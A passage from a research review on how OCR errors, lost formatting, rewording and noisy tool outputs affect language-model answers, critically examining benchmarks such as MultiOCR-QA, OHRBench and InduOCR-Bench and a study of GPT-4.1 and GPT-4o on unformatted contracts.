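Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the judgments more predictable, especially when the prompt contained irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became much more consistent across versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistent with or without the request, so asking for reasoning may help stronger models less. These results measure the effect of asking for reasoning in the prompt, so they don't show how models trained to reason compare with models that weren't.

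Results on ethical dilemmas were more mixed. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 23 models whether they agreed with a proposed decision, such as robbing a store to pay for medical care. They phrased each proposal in four ways, including "should" and "should not". A consistent model that agrees with one of those two would disagree with the other. The researchers converted the replies into rates of support for the action and subtracted the lowest rate from the highest, so a score of 0 means wording had no effect and 1 means it completely reversed the decision.

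The average over all models was 0.52. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.48 in its non-reasoning version and 0.23 in its reasoning version. Other model families improved less, and in some scenarios reasoning made a model less consistent. The two versions of a model may also differ in their training, and every prompt already included an instruction to think through the ethical considerations first. The comparison therefore shows the effect of switching versions but doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

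A negated sentence is also harder than a missing space, because the model has to keep track of which claim its answer supports. Reasoning may help with negation but not with a damaged prompt.

### Agents that receive noisy input

An agent is a model that takes several steps toward a goal, often calling other software and reading the results. It might misread a badly formatted request at the start and carry the mistake through every later step.

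In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) measured how often agents changed their answers when a question was reworded and when its presentation was changed by reordering sentences, turning statements into a bulleted list or adding an irrelevant sentence. They tested ten models, mostly small but including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on mathematics and on questions that combine facts from several documents. After matching the edits for size, they found that rewording changed answers 19.7 percentage points more often than changing the presentation did.

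The paper's own checks considerably weaken this apparent evidence that agents are much more sensitive to wording than to layout. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, wrote the rewordings, and the slightly larger Qwen2.5-7B judged whether they kept the meaning, so some of the "changed" answers may be correct answers to changed questions. A second judge agreed only moderately with the first, and under its verdicts the gap between wording and layout was in the expected direction in just 20 of 36 comparisons. On an eleventh model, tested with 200 questions per setting instead of 20 to 50, the gap was about 1 point.

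The small gap on the eleventh model is easier to reconcile with the results from Romanou and colleagues. In their tests, paraphrases written by GPT-4o barely reduced any model's performance except GPT-5's.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models as agents that serve customers, place orders or search for information. In some tests, the user's messages contained vague or contradictory requests and changes of topic. In others, the replies from software tools contained errors, missing data and misleading content. A language model wrote these disturbances, using instructions that the researchers had tuned to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping each task solvable.

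GPT-5.2, one of the best performers, completed 81 percent of the tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. It completed 72 percent with noisy users and 61 percent with noisy tools. Most of this noise is faulty content rather than faulty formatting, so we can't infer from these losses how a broken table or stray markup would affect the same agent.

The study is still useful on the question of reasoning, because it ran seven models with thinking both on and off. These are their success rates on τ²-bench with clean tools and with noisy ones:

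| Model | Thinking off | Drop | Thinking on | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 48% | 23 | 73% → 57% | 16 |
| GLM-4.6 | 74% → 48% | 26 | 75% → 56% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% → 41% | 24 | 69% → 46% | 23 |
| GLM-4.5 | 62% → 42% | 20 | 70% → 49% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% → 37% | 22 | 60% → 37% | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% → 31% | 25 | 58% → 31% | 27 |
| Qwen3-Max | 57% → 34% | 23 | 87% → 56% | 31 |

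The scores varied by up to 4 points between runs, so a difference of 1 or 2 points between drops is not meaningful. Thinking clearly reduced the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6, made little difference for four models, and increased the drop for Qwen3-Max, whose score on the clean tasks had risen 30 points and so had much further to fall. For an agent with unreliable tools, the success rate under noise is probably a better basis for choosing a setting than the drop. By that measure, thinking helped five of the seven models and hurt none.

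## What do OCR errors do to answers, and which models lose most?

Scanning can damage a document in three ways. It can get characters wrong, it can scramble the structure or leave stray markup behind, and it can lose visual marks, such as strikethrough, that carry meaning. Wrong characters lowered the scores of all six models in a large test on historical texts, and the bigger models were only sometimes less affected than the small ones. The effect of stray markup varied more between models. The same OCR output lowered one model's score five times as much as that of another model of similar size and accuracy. A better language model helps little when scanning removes a meaningful mark, because the information is gone.

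### Wrong characters in historical texts

*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) uses old books, manuscripts and newspapers that exist in two versions, the raw OCR output and a corrected transcript. Most came from a 2019 competition on correcting OCR errors. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to pick short facts out of the corrected text and write a question about each. The competition had few English pages, so they added 10,000 questions about American newspapers from 1800 to 1920. The full set has about 60,000 questions in English, French and German. Six open models answered them once with the raw text and once with the corrected text.

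The usual measure of OCR damage is the character error rate:

```
CER = (characters inserted + deleted + substituted) / characters in the correct text
```

The word error rate is the same measure applied to whole words. The raw English text had average error rates of 10 percent for characters and 26 percent for words. The French text had fewer errors, at 5 and 19 percent, and the German text had far more, at 28 and 87 percent.

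Piryani and colleagues scored the answers by exact match and by two looser measures, Contains and BERTScore. Contains checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token of the reply and the reference into a vector, pairs each token with its closest match on the other side, and averages the similarities. It gives credit for a paraphrase, but it can also give nearly full credit for a wrong date, because different years can have similar vectors.

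The three scores show very different losses for the same replies. For Llama 3.1 8B in English, raw text lowered BERTScore by 3.5 percent of its value, Contains by 12 percent and exact match by 23 percent. The exact-match drop means the least because the model usually wrote more than the bare answer and so rarely scored a match. Its exact-match score was only 0.34 percent on the corrected text and 0.27 percent on the raw text, a difference of less than one answer in a thousand.

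The Contains metric is more informative, but it penalizes faithful copying. In one German example, the OCR text has "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor), and the model repeats the misspelling in its answer. A reader would understand the answer, but Contains would mark it wrong because the correct spelling is missing.

These are the losses in points when the models read raw text instead of corrected text:

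| Model | English: BERTScore | English: Contains | French: BERTScore | French: Contains | German: BERTScore | German: Contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 11.8 | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.2 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
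| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

(The paper prints one of the English scores for Llama 3.1 8B as 08.42. The percentage beside it implies 48.42.)

In German, the two Llama models lost 5.6 and 5.4 points of BERTScore (8.7 and 8.4 percent of their scores), although one is nearly nine times the size of the other. The two Qwen models each lost 3.2 points. These results are only weak evidence that model family matters more than size, because the pattern disappears under the Contains metric and the German data are poor. Native speakers rated the German questions 1.6 out of 5 for relevance and the answers 1.6 for correctness, because even the "corrected" German text was full of errors.

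By the Contains metric, the large Llama and Qwen models each lost about a third less than their smaller counterparts in English, where the questions were better, but about the same in French. Mixtral lost the least BERTScore in all three languages, although the paper calls it the most vulnerable model. Its scores were often low on both clean and OCR text, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to OCR errors.

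French answers suffered more than English ones, even though the French text had half the rate of character errors. French reference answers were longer, at 3.1 words against 2.1, so a wrong letter was more likely to fall inside one. The measured English losses are probably also too small, because GPT-3.5 produced the "corrected" version of the American newspapers and may have left errors in place. On 513 English questions whose text people had corrected by hand, Gemma 2 lost 11.9 points on the Contains metric, three times its loss on the whole English set.

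The researchers grouped passages by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions they contained and tested Gemma 2 on each group. Substitutions lowered BERTScore the most in both English and French. In English they were also by far the most common error, averaging 75 per passage, so the passages with the most substitutions were probably the worst scans overall. The French result is better evidence that substitutions themselves do the most harm, because deletions were more common there. The comparison between insertions and deletions is hard to use because the paper gives "insertion" two opposite meanings. In a figure it means a character that someone must add to fix the text, but in the discussion it means one that the OCR software added.

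### Words broken by spaces

OCR software also puts spaces inside words, so that "international" can come out as "int er nation al". In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted such spaces at eleven rates, from none to one between every pair of letters. Their main test was absence detection, in which a model gets a document and a copy with some lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. The documents were contracts, code changes, and long sets of mathematics problems with solutions.

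More damage did not always mean lower scores. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst when words were broken at intermediate rates, and partly recovered when every letter stood alone. GPT-5.2's scores varied the least and Haiku's fell the furthest. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores mostly declined as the rate rose. Turning on thinking raised GPT-5.2's scores on contracts throughout but did not help Gemini in most conditions, so reasoning had mixed results on broken words, as it did on typos.

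Tong and colleagues suggest that these models read normal text as words and fully separated text as letters, and that neither method works well on a mixture. The scoring could also explain the losses, because a listed line counts only if it matches the original exactly, apart from capitals. A model that noticed a missing line but tidied its spacing while copying it would get no credit. Irregular spaces are harder to copy than a space after every letter. Tong and colleagues say that the losses mostly reflect lines the models failed to detect, but a score that ignored spaces would help check this.

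Results on tasks that need no copying support this caution. On single school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 and Haiku stayed near their best scores at every rate, and only Gemini scored lower at middle rates. The paper also describes moderate damage as typical of OCR, which seems too pessimistic. If spaces are inserted in one in ten of the gaps between letters, an eight-letter word already has about an even chance of being split, and the worst scores came at higher rates than that.

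### Scrambled structure and stray markup

Zhang and colleagues separated content errors from formatting errors in OHRBench, a set of 8,498 questions about 1,261 PDF documents. They produced semantic noise by adding blur, creases, shadows and other faults to the page images and running three OCR programs on them. They produced formatting noise by editing the correct text with rules that added bold and italic commands, false headings and stray line breaks, swapped symbols in formulas for equivalent ones, and drew extra lines in tables. They applied these rules at rates of 10, 30 and 60 percent. Both types of noise had mild, moderate and severe levels.

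The researchers tested retrieval and answering separately before combining them. To test retrieval, they measured how much of the evidence appeared in the two passages the search returned. To test answering, they gave the language model the correct page, so a bad search couldn't lower its score.

Severe semantic noise cut the scores of most search methods and language models nearly in half. It hurt a keyword search, a search by meaning and all three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B). Formatting noise hardly affected questions about plain text. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, it lowered retrieval scores by up to 12.7 percent. Answer scores on those questions fell by up to 9.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and about 7 percent for Qwen2-72B.

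Retrieval partly cancels the larger model's advantage. Qwen2-72B handled formatting noise well when it had the right page, but its overall score fell when the noise caused the search to return the wrong one. The small models' overall scores changed less, but this is close to a floor effect rather than a sign of robustness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller change to the models' limited ability to use the retrieved passages.

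A converter can also read characters well but put them in the wrong order. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that reads page images, produced text closer to the correct version than MinerU, a conventional converter, did. But on questions that required joining separated paragraphs, the whole system scored 8.8 with Qwen's text, 17.8 with MinerU's, and 18.7 with the correct text, so MinerU's errors barely mattered for these questions.

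The clearest difference between language models appears in the paper's supplement. These are overall scores (F1, with both retrieval and answering) for three small models reading the same documents:

| Source of the text | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ext2Gen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 36.2 | 35.9 | 46.8 |
| Azure (Microsoft's OCR service) | 33.8 | 24.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.5 | 30.7 | 40.9 |
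| MinerU | 30.5 | 28.5 | 37.6 |

Azure's text had the fewest errors of the three OCR sources. Two of the models had their best OCR result with it, but Llama-3.1-8B had its worst, losing 11.9 points compared with 2.4 for Qwen2-7B. After looking through the outputs, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the custom formatting tags Azure adds caused Llama's drop.

They take the table as evidence that stronger models cope better with formatting noise. But Llama and Qwen2-7B scored almost the same on correct text, so strength can't explain the gap between them. Ext2Gen, which is Llama-3.1-8B with extra training in answering from retrieved passages, lost only 4.0 points. It has the same size and basic design as Llama, so the extra training is the most likely reason for its smaller drop.

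The best notation for tables also differed between retrieval and answering. HTML tables were harder to retrieve than Markdown or LaTeX ones. Once a model had the right page, it answered worst from Markdown tables, because Markdown can't represent merged cells.

### Correct characters, lost meaning

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) includes a contract in which the parties had crossed out a deadline of ninety days and a penalty of $5,000 a day. The terms in force were sixty days and $2,000. The OCR software read every character correctly but dropped the lines through the old terms, producing "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". A language model given this text could not identify the valid terms and attributed the problem to "drafting errors".

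The model was wrong about the cause, but its warning was useful. A lawyer who read it would probably check the original. If the model had instead stated the deadline as ninety days, the lawyer would have had no reason to check.

Sun and colleagues built InduOCR-Bench to measure such failures. It contains 570 documents, mainly from business, which cover eleven difficult types and some ordinary pages. They ran ten converters on the documents and passed the text to the same search system, with GPT-5 writing the answers. These are average scores for some of the types:

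| Document type | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning carried by color, bold or underlining | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Different fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Tables that continue across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |

GPT-5 answered questions about watermarked documents far more often than questions about those in the first row, even though OCR accuracy was slightly lower for the watermarked ones. A watermark mostly damages a few letters, which the surrounding words help a reader restore. But when OCR drops the line through a crossed-out number, the surrounding words don't show that the number was crossed out.

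The search usually still found the right passage when visual marks were missing. Compared with a perfect transcript, PaddleOCR-VL, one of the best converters, reduced the evidence in the retrieved text by 10.6 points but answer accuracy by 41.2 points. On very wide and very long pages, both fell by 20 to 22 points, which suggests the search was the main problem there.

The researchers wrote the questions for this type by hand and asked specifically about things like underlined text and red notes, which any reader of a plain transcript would struggle with. The 52.8 percent should therefore not be taken as the failure rate for ordinary formatted documents. The size of the losses is also uncertain, because the paper reports that perfect text gave 100 percent accuracy throughout in one place and an average of 89.8 percent for GPT-5 in another. Because GPT-5 wrote all the answers, the study can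 be used to rank converters but not language models.

Giving GPT-5 the page images instead of the retrieved text raised its accuracy on documents with visual marks from 40.3 to 51.6 percent, but lowered its average over all document types from 73.5 to 52.9 percent.

### How well do models repair OCR text?

A language model can also correct the text before anyone searches it or asks questions about it. Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, tested this on Swiss newspapers. They transcribed 94 snippets by hand, ran five OCR programs on the scans and asked ten language models to correct the output. The first two columns give the average reduction in errors over the five programs. The last column gives the character error rate after repair of the cleanest OCR text, which started at 2.90 percent:

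| Model | Fewer character errors | Fewer word errors | Cleanest text after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 45% | 3.03% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 56% | 1.93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 58% | 1.71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 60% | 1.75% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 44% | 61% | 1.53% |
| Gemma 4 | 35% | 56% | 1.91% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 30% | 53% | 2.24% |
| Qwen3-32B | −2% | 36% | 3.42% |

OpenAI's models improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and much of the progress came from handling cleaner text better (last column). GPT-4o repaired bad text well but added errors to the two cleanest OCR outputs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 improved even those.

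Qwen3-32B's corrections left 36 percent fewer wrong words but slightly more wrong characters. Konstantinidis and colleagues explain that smaller models tend to add text of their own. If Qwen repaired many words with a single wrong letter and sometimes added a phrase, its word errors could fall while its character errors rose. With only 94 snippets, a few long additions could also greatly affect the average.

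### Does skill at repair make answers steadier?

A model that can correct a damaged passage should in principle be able to answer questions about it uncorrected, and correcting the text first has improved answers only slightly. Konstantinidis and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash repair the text from Apple's OCR program, which lowered the word error rate on the transcribed snippets from 12.3 to 7.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini then answered 384 questions from the archive. In the best version of the system, which retrieved ten passages, the repair raised the correctness score from 63.6 to 65.9. In some simpler versions, it made no difference or lowered the score slightly.

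The researchers conclude that repairing OCR errors is less essential when the goal is to answer questions, because the model can often answer correctly despite them. That is reasonable for text in which seven out of eight words are correct, but it may not hold for the German texts in MultiOCR-QA.

In *REVISE*, Shim, Hong and Lim (2026) also found that repairing OCR errors improved how the text looked more than it improved the answers. They trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters to repair OCR errors, using 30,000 passages with artificial ones. When GPT-4o-mini compared the repaired and original text of 100 web pages, it preferred the repaired version 94 times. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose by only 0.8 percent on questions about such pages and 0.4 percent on questions about receipts. A Gemma 2 model's scores rose by 2.6 percent on the pages and 1.4 percent on the receipts.

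Repair helped more with search. On DUDE, a varied collection of documents, the share of searches that found the right document rose from 25.3 to 29.8 percent on average. A version of the model that repaired only the order of columns reached 30.8 percent. But on another collection, the text it produced matched the questions less well than the unrepaired OCR did. Shim and colleagues suggest that models trained on one kind of error may "correct" it where it doesn't exist.

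A 2024 test gives a more direct view of whether models use their repair skills when they answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, added simulated OCR errors to 1,000 MMLU questions. Mistral-7B answered them as they stood and again after one of three models had tried to correct them:

| Word error rate | No repair | Repaired by ChatGPT-3.5 | Repaired by Mistral-7B | Repaired by Llama-2-7B |
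|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 50.4% | 50.8% | 46.6% | 45.1% |
| 5.4% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 47.1% | 46.6% |
| 14.9% | 46.8% | 48.5% | 47.7% | 46.1% |
| 24.7% | 43.9% | 48.9% | 46.9% | 44.2% |
| 35.0% | 45.3% | 45.9% | 47.0% | 42.0% |

When Mistral corrected the questions before answering them, its accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.7 points at the two highest error rates. It can therefore probably correct some errors that it doesn't correct when answering directly, though with 1,000 questions, differences this small could partly be chance. On clean questions, accuracy fell by 3.8 points with Mistral's corrections and by 5.3 with Llama-2's, because both models changed text that had no errors. Llama-2 sometimes left out the question itself.

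Piryani and colleagues had Gemma 2 repair the hand-checked English passages before answering. Exact match rose from 9.4 to 12.3 percent, but Contains fell from 46.2 to 43.1 percent. Repair may have restored the spelling of some answers and changed the wording of others. They write that repair improved all three scores, but their table contradicts this. Correcting the answers afterwards, without the passage, lowered all three scores.

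### Silent changes to the text

A model that repairs text can also normalize it, replacing the printed text with what would usually be printed. Konstantinidis and colleagues include a small example of this in a successful repair by Gemini 3 Pro. The OCR software had correctly read "A cette heure" ("at this hour") in an old newspaper, but Gemini changed it to "À cette heure", adding the accent that modern French prefers. The meaning is the same, but the transcript no longer matches the page.

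A model that corrects errors in a question can also change words that were correct. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a question about Darwin's "mechanism" of natural selection had only grammatical errors. Mistral corrected them but also replaced "mechanism" with "theory". That would not change the answer to this question, but a similar substitution in a contract or a law might.

The risk of miscorrection is greatest when the original text is unusual but right. A rare surname, an old spelling or an unexpected total can look like an OCR error, and the better a model is at predicting ordinary text, the more plausible its replacement will be.

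None of these studies measured how often models do this silently while answering. Detecting a change by character error rate requires both the model's repaired text, written out, and a correct transcript. Tests of answers detect only changes that affect the answer, so a model could score well on both measures and still misquote a document.

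## Why did GPT-4.1 lose accuracy on unformatted contracts when GPT-4o did not?

On short tasks, GPT-4.1's scores varied by only about 3 points between templates. On contracts without their line breaks, it lost almost 20 points, while GPT-4o lost about 1. *The Hidden Structure* (Braun, Lilienbeck and Mentjukov, 2025), a study from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reported the contract results and concluded that GPT-4o is more robust. More likely, GPT-4o lost little because its score was already low. Even on well-formatted contracts, it scored about as low as GPT-4.1 did on those without line breaks. The cause of GPT-4.1's drop is less certain because of how the study chose and scored its questions.

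### The test

The contracts come from the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, which *CUAD* (2021) introduced with 510 contracts and 13,101 labeled clauses. Braun and colleagues asked about four topics: exclusivity, promises not to compete, promises not to solicit the other party's customers, and exceptions to such restrictions. The model received a whole contract and one question, such as whether the contract contains a non-compete clause. It had to answer yes or no and, if yes, quote the clause exactly.

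Each contract came in five forms:

- the original text file from the dataset, with its paragraph breaks and indentation
- the same file after a program had removed line breaks
- the output of Microsoft's Azure OCR, run on images of the contract's pages
- a plain-text transcription of the images by GPT-4o
- a Markdown transcription of the images, also by GPT-4o

The second form is the most useful because it changes the structure without adding OCR errors. How much structure it removes is unclear, since the abstract describes text "cleaned of line breaks" but the methods section mentions removing only excess ones.

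These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Input | GPT-4o, first prompt | GPT-4.1, first prompt | GPT-4o, second prompt | GPT-4.1, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 48.6 | 67.8 | 50.1 | 77.5 |
| Line breaks removed | 47.2 | 48.1 | – | – |
| Azure OCR | 47.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o transcription, plain | 47.4 | 67.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o transcription, Markdown | 47.6 | 66.9 | 52.3 | 80.0 |

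With the first prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 67 or 68 percent on the three well-structured forms and 48 or 49 percent on the other two. OCR text lowered accuracy no more than removing line breaks did, so OCR character errors probably had little effect. The researchers made the images from the PDFs instead of scanning paper, so the OCR software would have had clean pages to read.

The paper reports 928 questions per run and no repeated runs. With that many questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain a drop of almost 20 points. It could explain Markdown's 2.4-point lead over the original text under the second prompt.

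### Telling the model what to expect

The first prompt put the task in the user's message, next to the contract. The system message, where developers put standing instructions, told the model only to be a helpful assistant. The second prompt put the task in the system message instead and told the model to expect structured Markdown or plain text.

Announcing the format raised all of GPT-4.1's scores but did not make up for a bad conversion. Its score rose by 7.8 points on OCR text and 13.1 on Markdown, so the gap between the two grew from 17.9 to 23.2 points.

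Braun and colleagues credit much of the gain to "meta-cognitive priming", meaning that the announcement prepares the model to use the structure. But the second prompt also moved the task instructions. OCR text has little structure to use, so most of its 7.8-point gain probably came from that move. If the move helped the other forms as much, the announcement accounts for at most 2 points of the gain on the original text and 5 on Markdown.

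Even those 5 points may not come from Markdown itself. The conversion prompt asked GPT-4o to structure the contract for "legal coherence and legal logic", so the Markdown may include some of GPT-4o's interpretation of the contract. The researchers also didn't test the second prompt on the text without line breaks, where it would have been most informative.

### GPT-4.1 is the newer model

Braun and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as available before GPT-4o's wide release, and they advise law firms to check older software for the same weakness. But OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that GPT-4o reached developers first, on May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI announced it in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). GPT-4.1 followed on April 14, 2025. Braun and colleagues don't say which version of GPT-4o they used, but even the November 2024 update came out before GPT-4.1.

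GPT-4.1, the newer model, was more accurate than GPT-4o but also more sensitive to structure. A firm that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have gained 19 points on the original text, but only 1 or 2 on OCR text or text without line breaks. GPT-4.1 scored at least as well as GPT-4o in every format, so even a firm with badly converted contracts had no reason to prefer GPT-4o for its consistency across formats.

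### Was GPT-4o already at the floor?

A floor effect would explain why GPT-4o's score hardly moved, but a model could in principle score zero, so a floor near 48% needs its own explanation. It may be that the right answer to a little under half of the questions is "No", which doesn't require a quotation. A model that got all of those questions right but never quoted a clause acceptably would then score about 48%.

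The paper doesn't report how many questions had "No" as the answer, and its description of the questions is inconsistent. The main text describes 928 questions on four topics, but the appendix lists 35 kinds of question, including governing law and insurance, and only 292 of the items concern the four topics.

The figures would be consistent if the researchers asked all four questions about each of 232 contracts, for a total of 928, and the appendix counts only contracts that contain the relevant clause. The governing law count of 194 supports this, because it is 84 percent of 232, and *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) lists such a clause in 81 percent of the dataset's test contracts.

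If this reconstruction is right, 636 of the 928 questions had the answer "No". Always answering "No" would then score 68.5%, which is higher than GPT-4o scored in any format and higher than GPT-4.1 scored in any format with the first prompt. The reconstruction doesn't explain why none of the sixteen accuracies in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 928. The paper may have averaged the scores in some way it doesn't describe.

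On this reading, to score 48% without line breaks, GPT-4.1 must have been marked wrong on about three in ten or more of the questions whose correct answer was "No". It may have reported clauses that weren't there, or the scoring program may have rejected correct answers.

GPT-4.1 may have lost accuracy by returning clauses when the contract had no relevant one. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on all 41 clause types in the dataset. The F1 and F2 scores imply that it returned a clause for about a fifth of the questions that had none, even though the prompt told it to write "no related clause". The first prompt in the Osborne Clarke study asked for "the exact wording of the found clause" without saying what to do if there wasn't one.

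GPT-4o may also have lost marks because of how it wrote its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports in a footnote that GPT-4o's score on the science test GPQA rose from about 46% to 54% when OpenAI used a model instead of pattern matching to extract its answers. GPT-4.1's score changed by less than 1 point. If a rigid scoring rule rejected many of GPT-4o's replies regardless of how the contracts were formatted, its accuracy would look steady even if it read the unformatted contracts poorly.

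None of this explains why GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to GPT-4o's level. A floor effect could only explain why GPT-4o showed no drop.

### Did the quotations fail to match?

The scoring rule could have caused the drop even if GPT-4.1 found the right clauses. The paper gave credit only for quotations that matched the reference word for word. If the reference kept its original line breaks and GPT-4.1 copied a clause from text without them, a strict comparison would mark the quotation wrong.

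The scores on GPT-4o's transcriptions are evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o transcribed the contracts from images, so its line breaks probably differed from the dataset's in places. Yet GPT-4.1 scored 67.0% on the plain transcriptions, less than a point below its score on the original text. It did just as well on Markdown, which can add symbols inside a clause. Either the scoring program ignored such differences, or they affected few answers.

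Other signs also suggest that the matching was less strict than the paper describes. One reference answer in the appendix contains the marker `<omitted>` where the annotators skipped part of a sentence, and no verbatim quotation from the contract could match that. The paper also defines accuracy a second way, as the share of questions with a fully correct yes-or-no answer. If the program scored only that part, the quotations had no effect on accuracy. But then GPT-4o, at 47 to 49 percent with the first prompt, did no better than chance, which is hard to believe of a model reading clean contracts.

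The size of the drop also counts against this explanation. If only 292 questions needed a quotation, GPT-4.1 would have had to lose matches on 62 percent of them to fall by almost 20 points. It probably didn't have that many exact matches to begin with. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between GPT-4.1's quotations and the reference clauses by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of words in either. An identical quotation scores 1, and the average was 0.47, so at most 47 percent can have been identical. This is only a rough guide, because their prompt and mix of topics were different.

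A narrower version of the explanation is still possible. The paper doesn't give the rule for removing line breaks. If the rule deleted each break without adding a space, it would have joined the last word of one line to the first word of the next, and a faithful quotation would contain words that aren't in the reference. Azure's OCR could have caused different mismatches by starting a new line wherever the printed line ended. GPT-4o's transcriptions would have avoided both problems.

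Details like these affect scores on this dataset. Tekin fixed two matching rules, one for spaces and one for party names, and rescored the saved output of an older extraction model. The share of reference clauses it found rose from 77.7 to 82.0 percent. The dataset's official scorer is much more lenient than the one Braun and colleagues describe. It ignores most punctuation and accepts a quotation if its overlap with the reference is at least half.

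### Did GPT-4.1 use the structure?

Braun and colleagues prefer the explanation that GPT-4.1 interprets contracts more accurately when the formatting shows how they are organized. This is plausible for long documents, and the longest contract in the test set has about 301,000 characters, according to Liu and colleagues. Headings and paragraph breaks show where each clause starts and ends. They also help a reader connect an exception to the restriction it modifies, which one of the four topics requires.

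Removing line breaks loses less information than dropping a strikethrough, because most contracts number their sections and the numbers stay in the text. A careful reader could rebuild most of the structure, but that would take work, and GPT-4.1 writes no hidden reasoning before it answers.

A stronger model could lose more accuracy when a contract's structure is removed because it had benefited more from that structure. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to be better than GPT-4o at noticing relevant text in long inputs and ignoring distractions. In OpenAI's announcement of the model, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, reports that GPT-4.1 was 17 percent more accurate than GPT-4o at reviewing several documents together. If GPT-4.1's advantage on contracts depended on visible sections, removing them would bring it down to about GPT-4o's level, which is what happened.

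*StrucChunk* (2026), a study of legal search, found that splitting documents at section boundaries was the most important factor in retrieving the right passages. This offers some indirect support because it shows that section boundaries help a search system, but a language model with the whole contract in its prompt has a different task.

I think the most likely main cause is that GPT-4.1 really does use a contract's structure. My main reason is that the quotation explanation fits the transcription scores so poorly. GPT-4.1 may still have understood the unformatted contracts just as well. A missing paragraph break may only have made it unsure where a clause ended, so it quoted one sentence too many.

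### What OpenAI's guide recommends

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-4.1* gives another reason the two models might respond differently to the same prompt. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, which inferred the user's intent more freely. Prompts written for those models may therefore work less well with GPT-4.1, but adding one clear sentence is usually enough to correct its behavior. This fits the effect of the second prompt, which raised GPT-4.1's score on the original text by 9.8 points and GPT-4o's by 1.6.

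Literal reading alone can't explain the effect of line breaks, because the first prompt was the same for all five forms, but it might explain the effect when combined with lost structure. A model that takes "the exact wording of the found clause" literally has to identify where the clause begins and ends, and line breaks are the easiest sign of that.

The guide recommends starting with Markdown to organize a prompt and says that XML, which wraps text in named tags, also works well. For prompts that contain many documents, OpenAI's tests favored two formats, shown here with an invented document:

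```
<doc id='7' title='Office lease'>Rent is due on the first of each month.</doc>

ID: 7 | TITLE: Office lease | CONTENT: Rent is due on the first of each month.
```

JSON did "particularly poorly" in those tests. The guide gives no scores for these formats. It also advises against XML tags when the documents contain a lot of XML, because the tags won't stand out.

This advice is about separating documents, so we can't use it to predict what happens when a single contract loses its paragraph breaks. The guide also says that OpenAI trained the model to understand structure robustly in a variety of formats. The contract results are compatible with that, since GPT-4.1 did equally well with plain text and Markdown under the first prompt. It had trouble only when the structure was missing or damaged.

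For long inputs, OpenAI found it best to put the instructions both before and after the documents. If the instructions appear only once, putting them before the documents works better than putting them after. Braun and colleagues put the instructions only before the contract in both prompts, so they did not test having them in both places.

### An experiment that could decide

The easiest first step would be to score the existing replies again, marking the yes-or-no answer and the quotation separately and ignoring spaces and line breaks in the quotation. Braun and colleagues had also begun using another model as a judge, but they saved those results for a later report.

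A new experiment could give both models three versions of each contract: the original, a copy with every line break replaced by a space, and a copy with the same number of breaks put back in random places. Several runs of each version would show how much the answers vary by chance. The explanations for GPT-4.1's drop predict different results:

| Explanation | Yes-or-no answers without line breaks | Quotations, ignoring spacing | Breaks in random places |
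|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations fail to match | No change | No change | No change |
| Model loses track of where clauses end | Little change | Too long or too short | Don't help |
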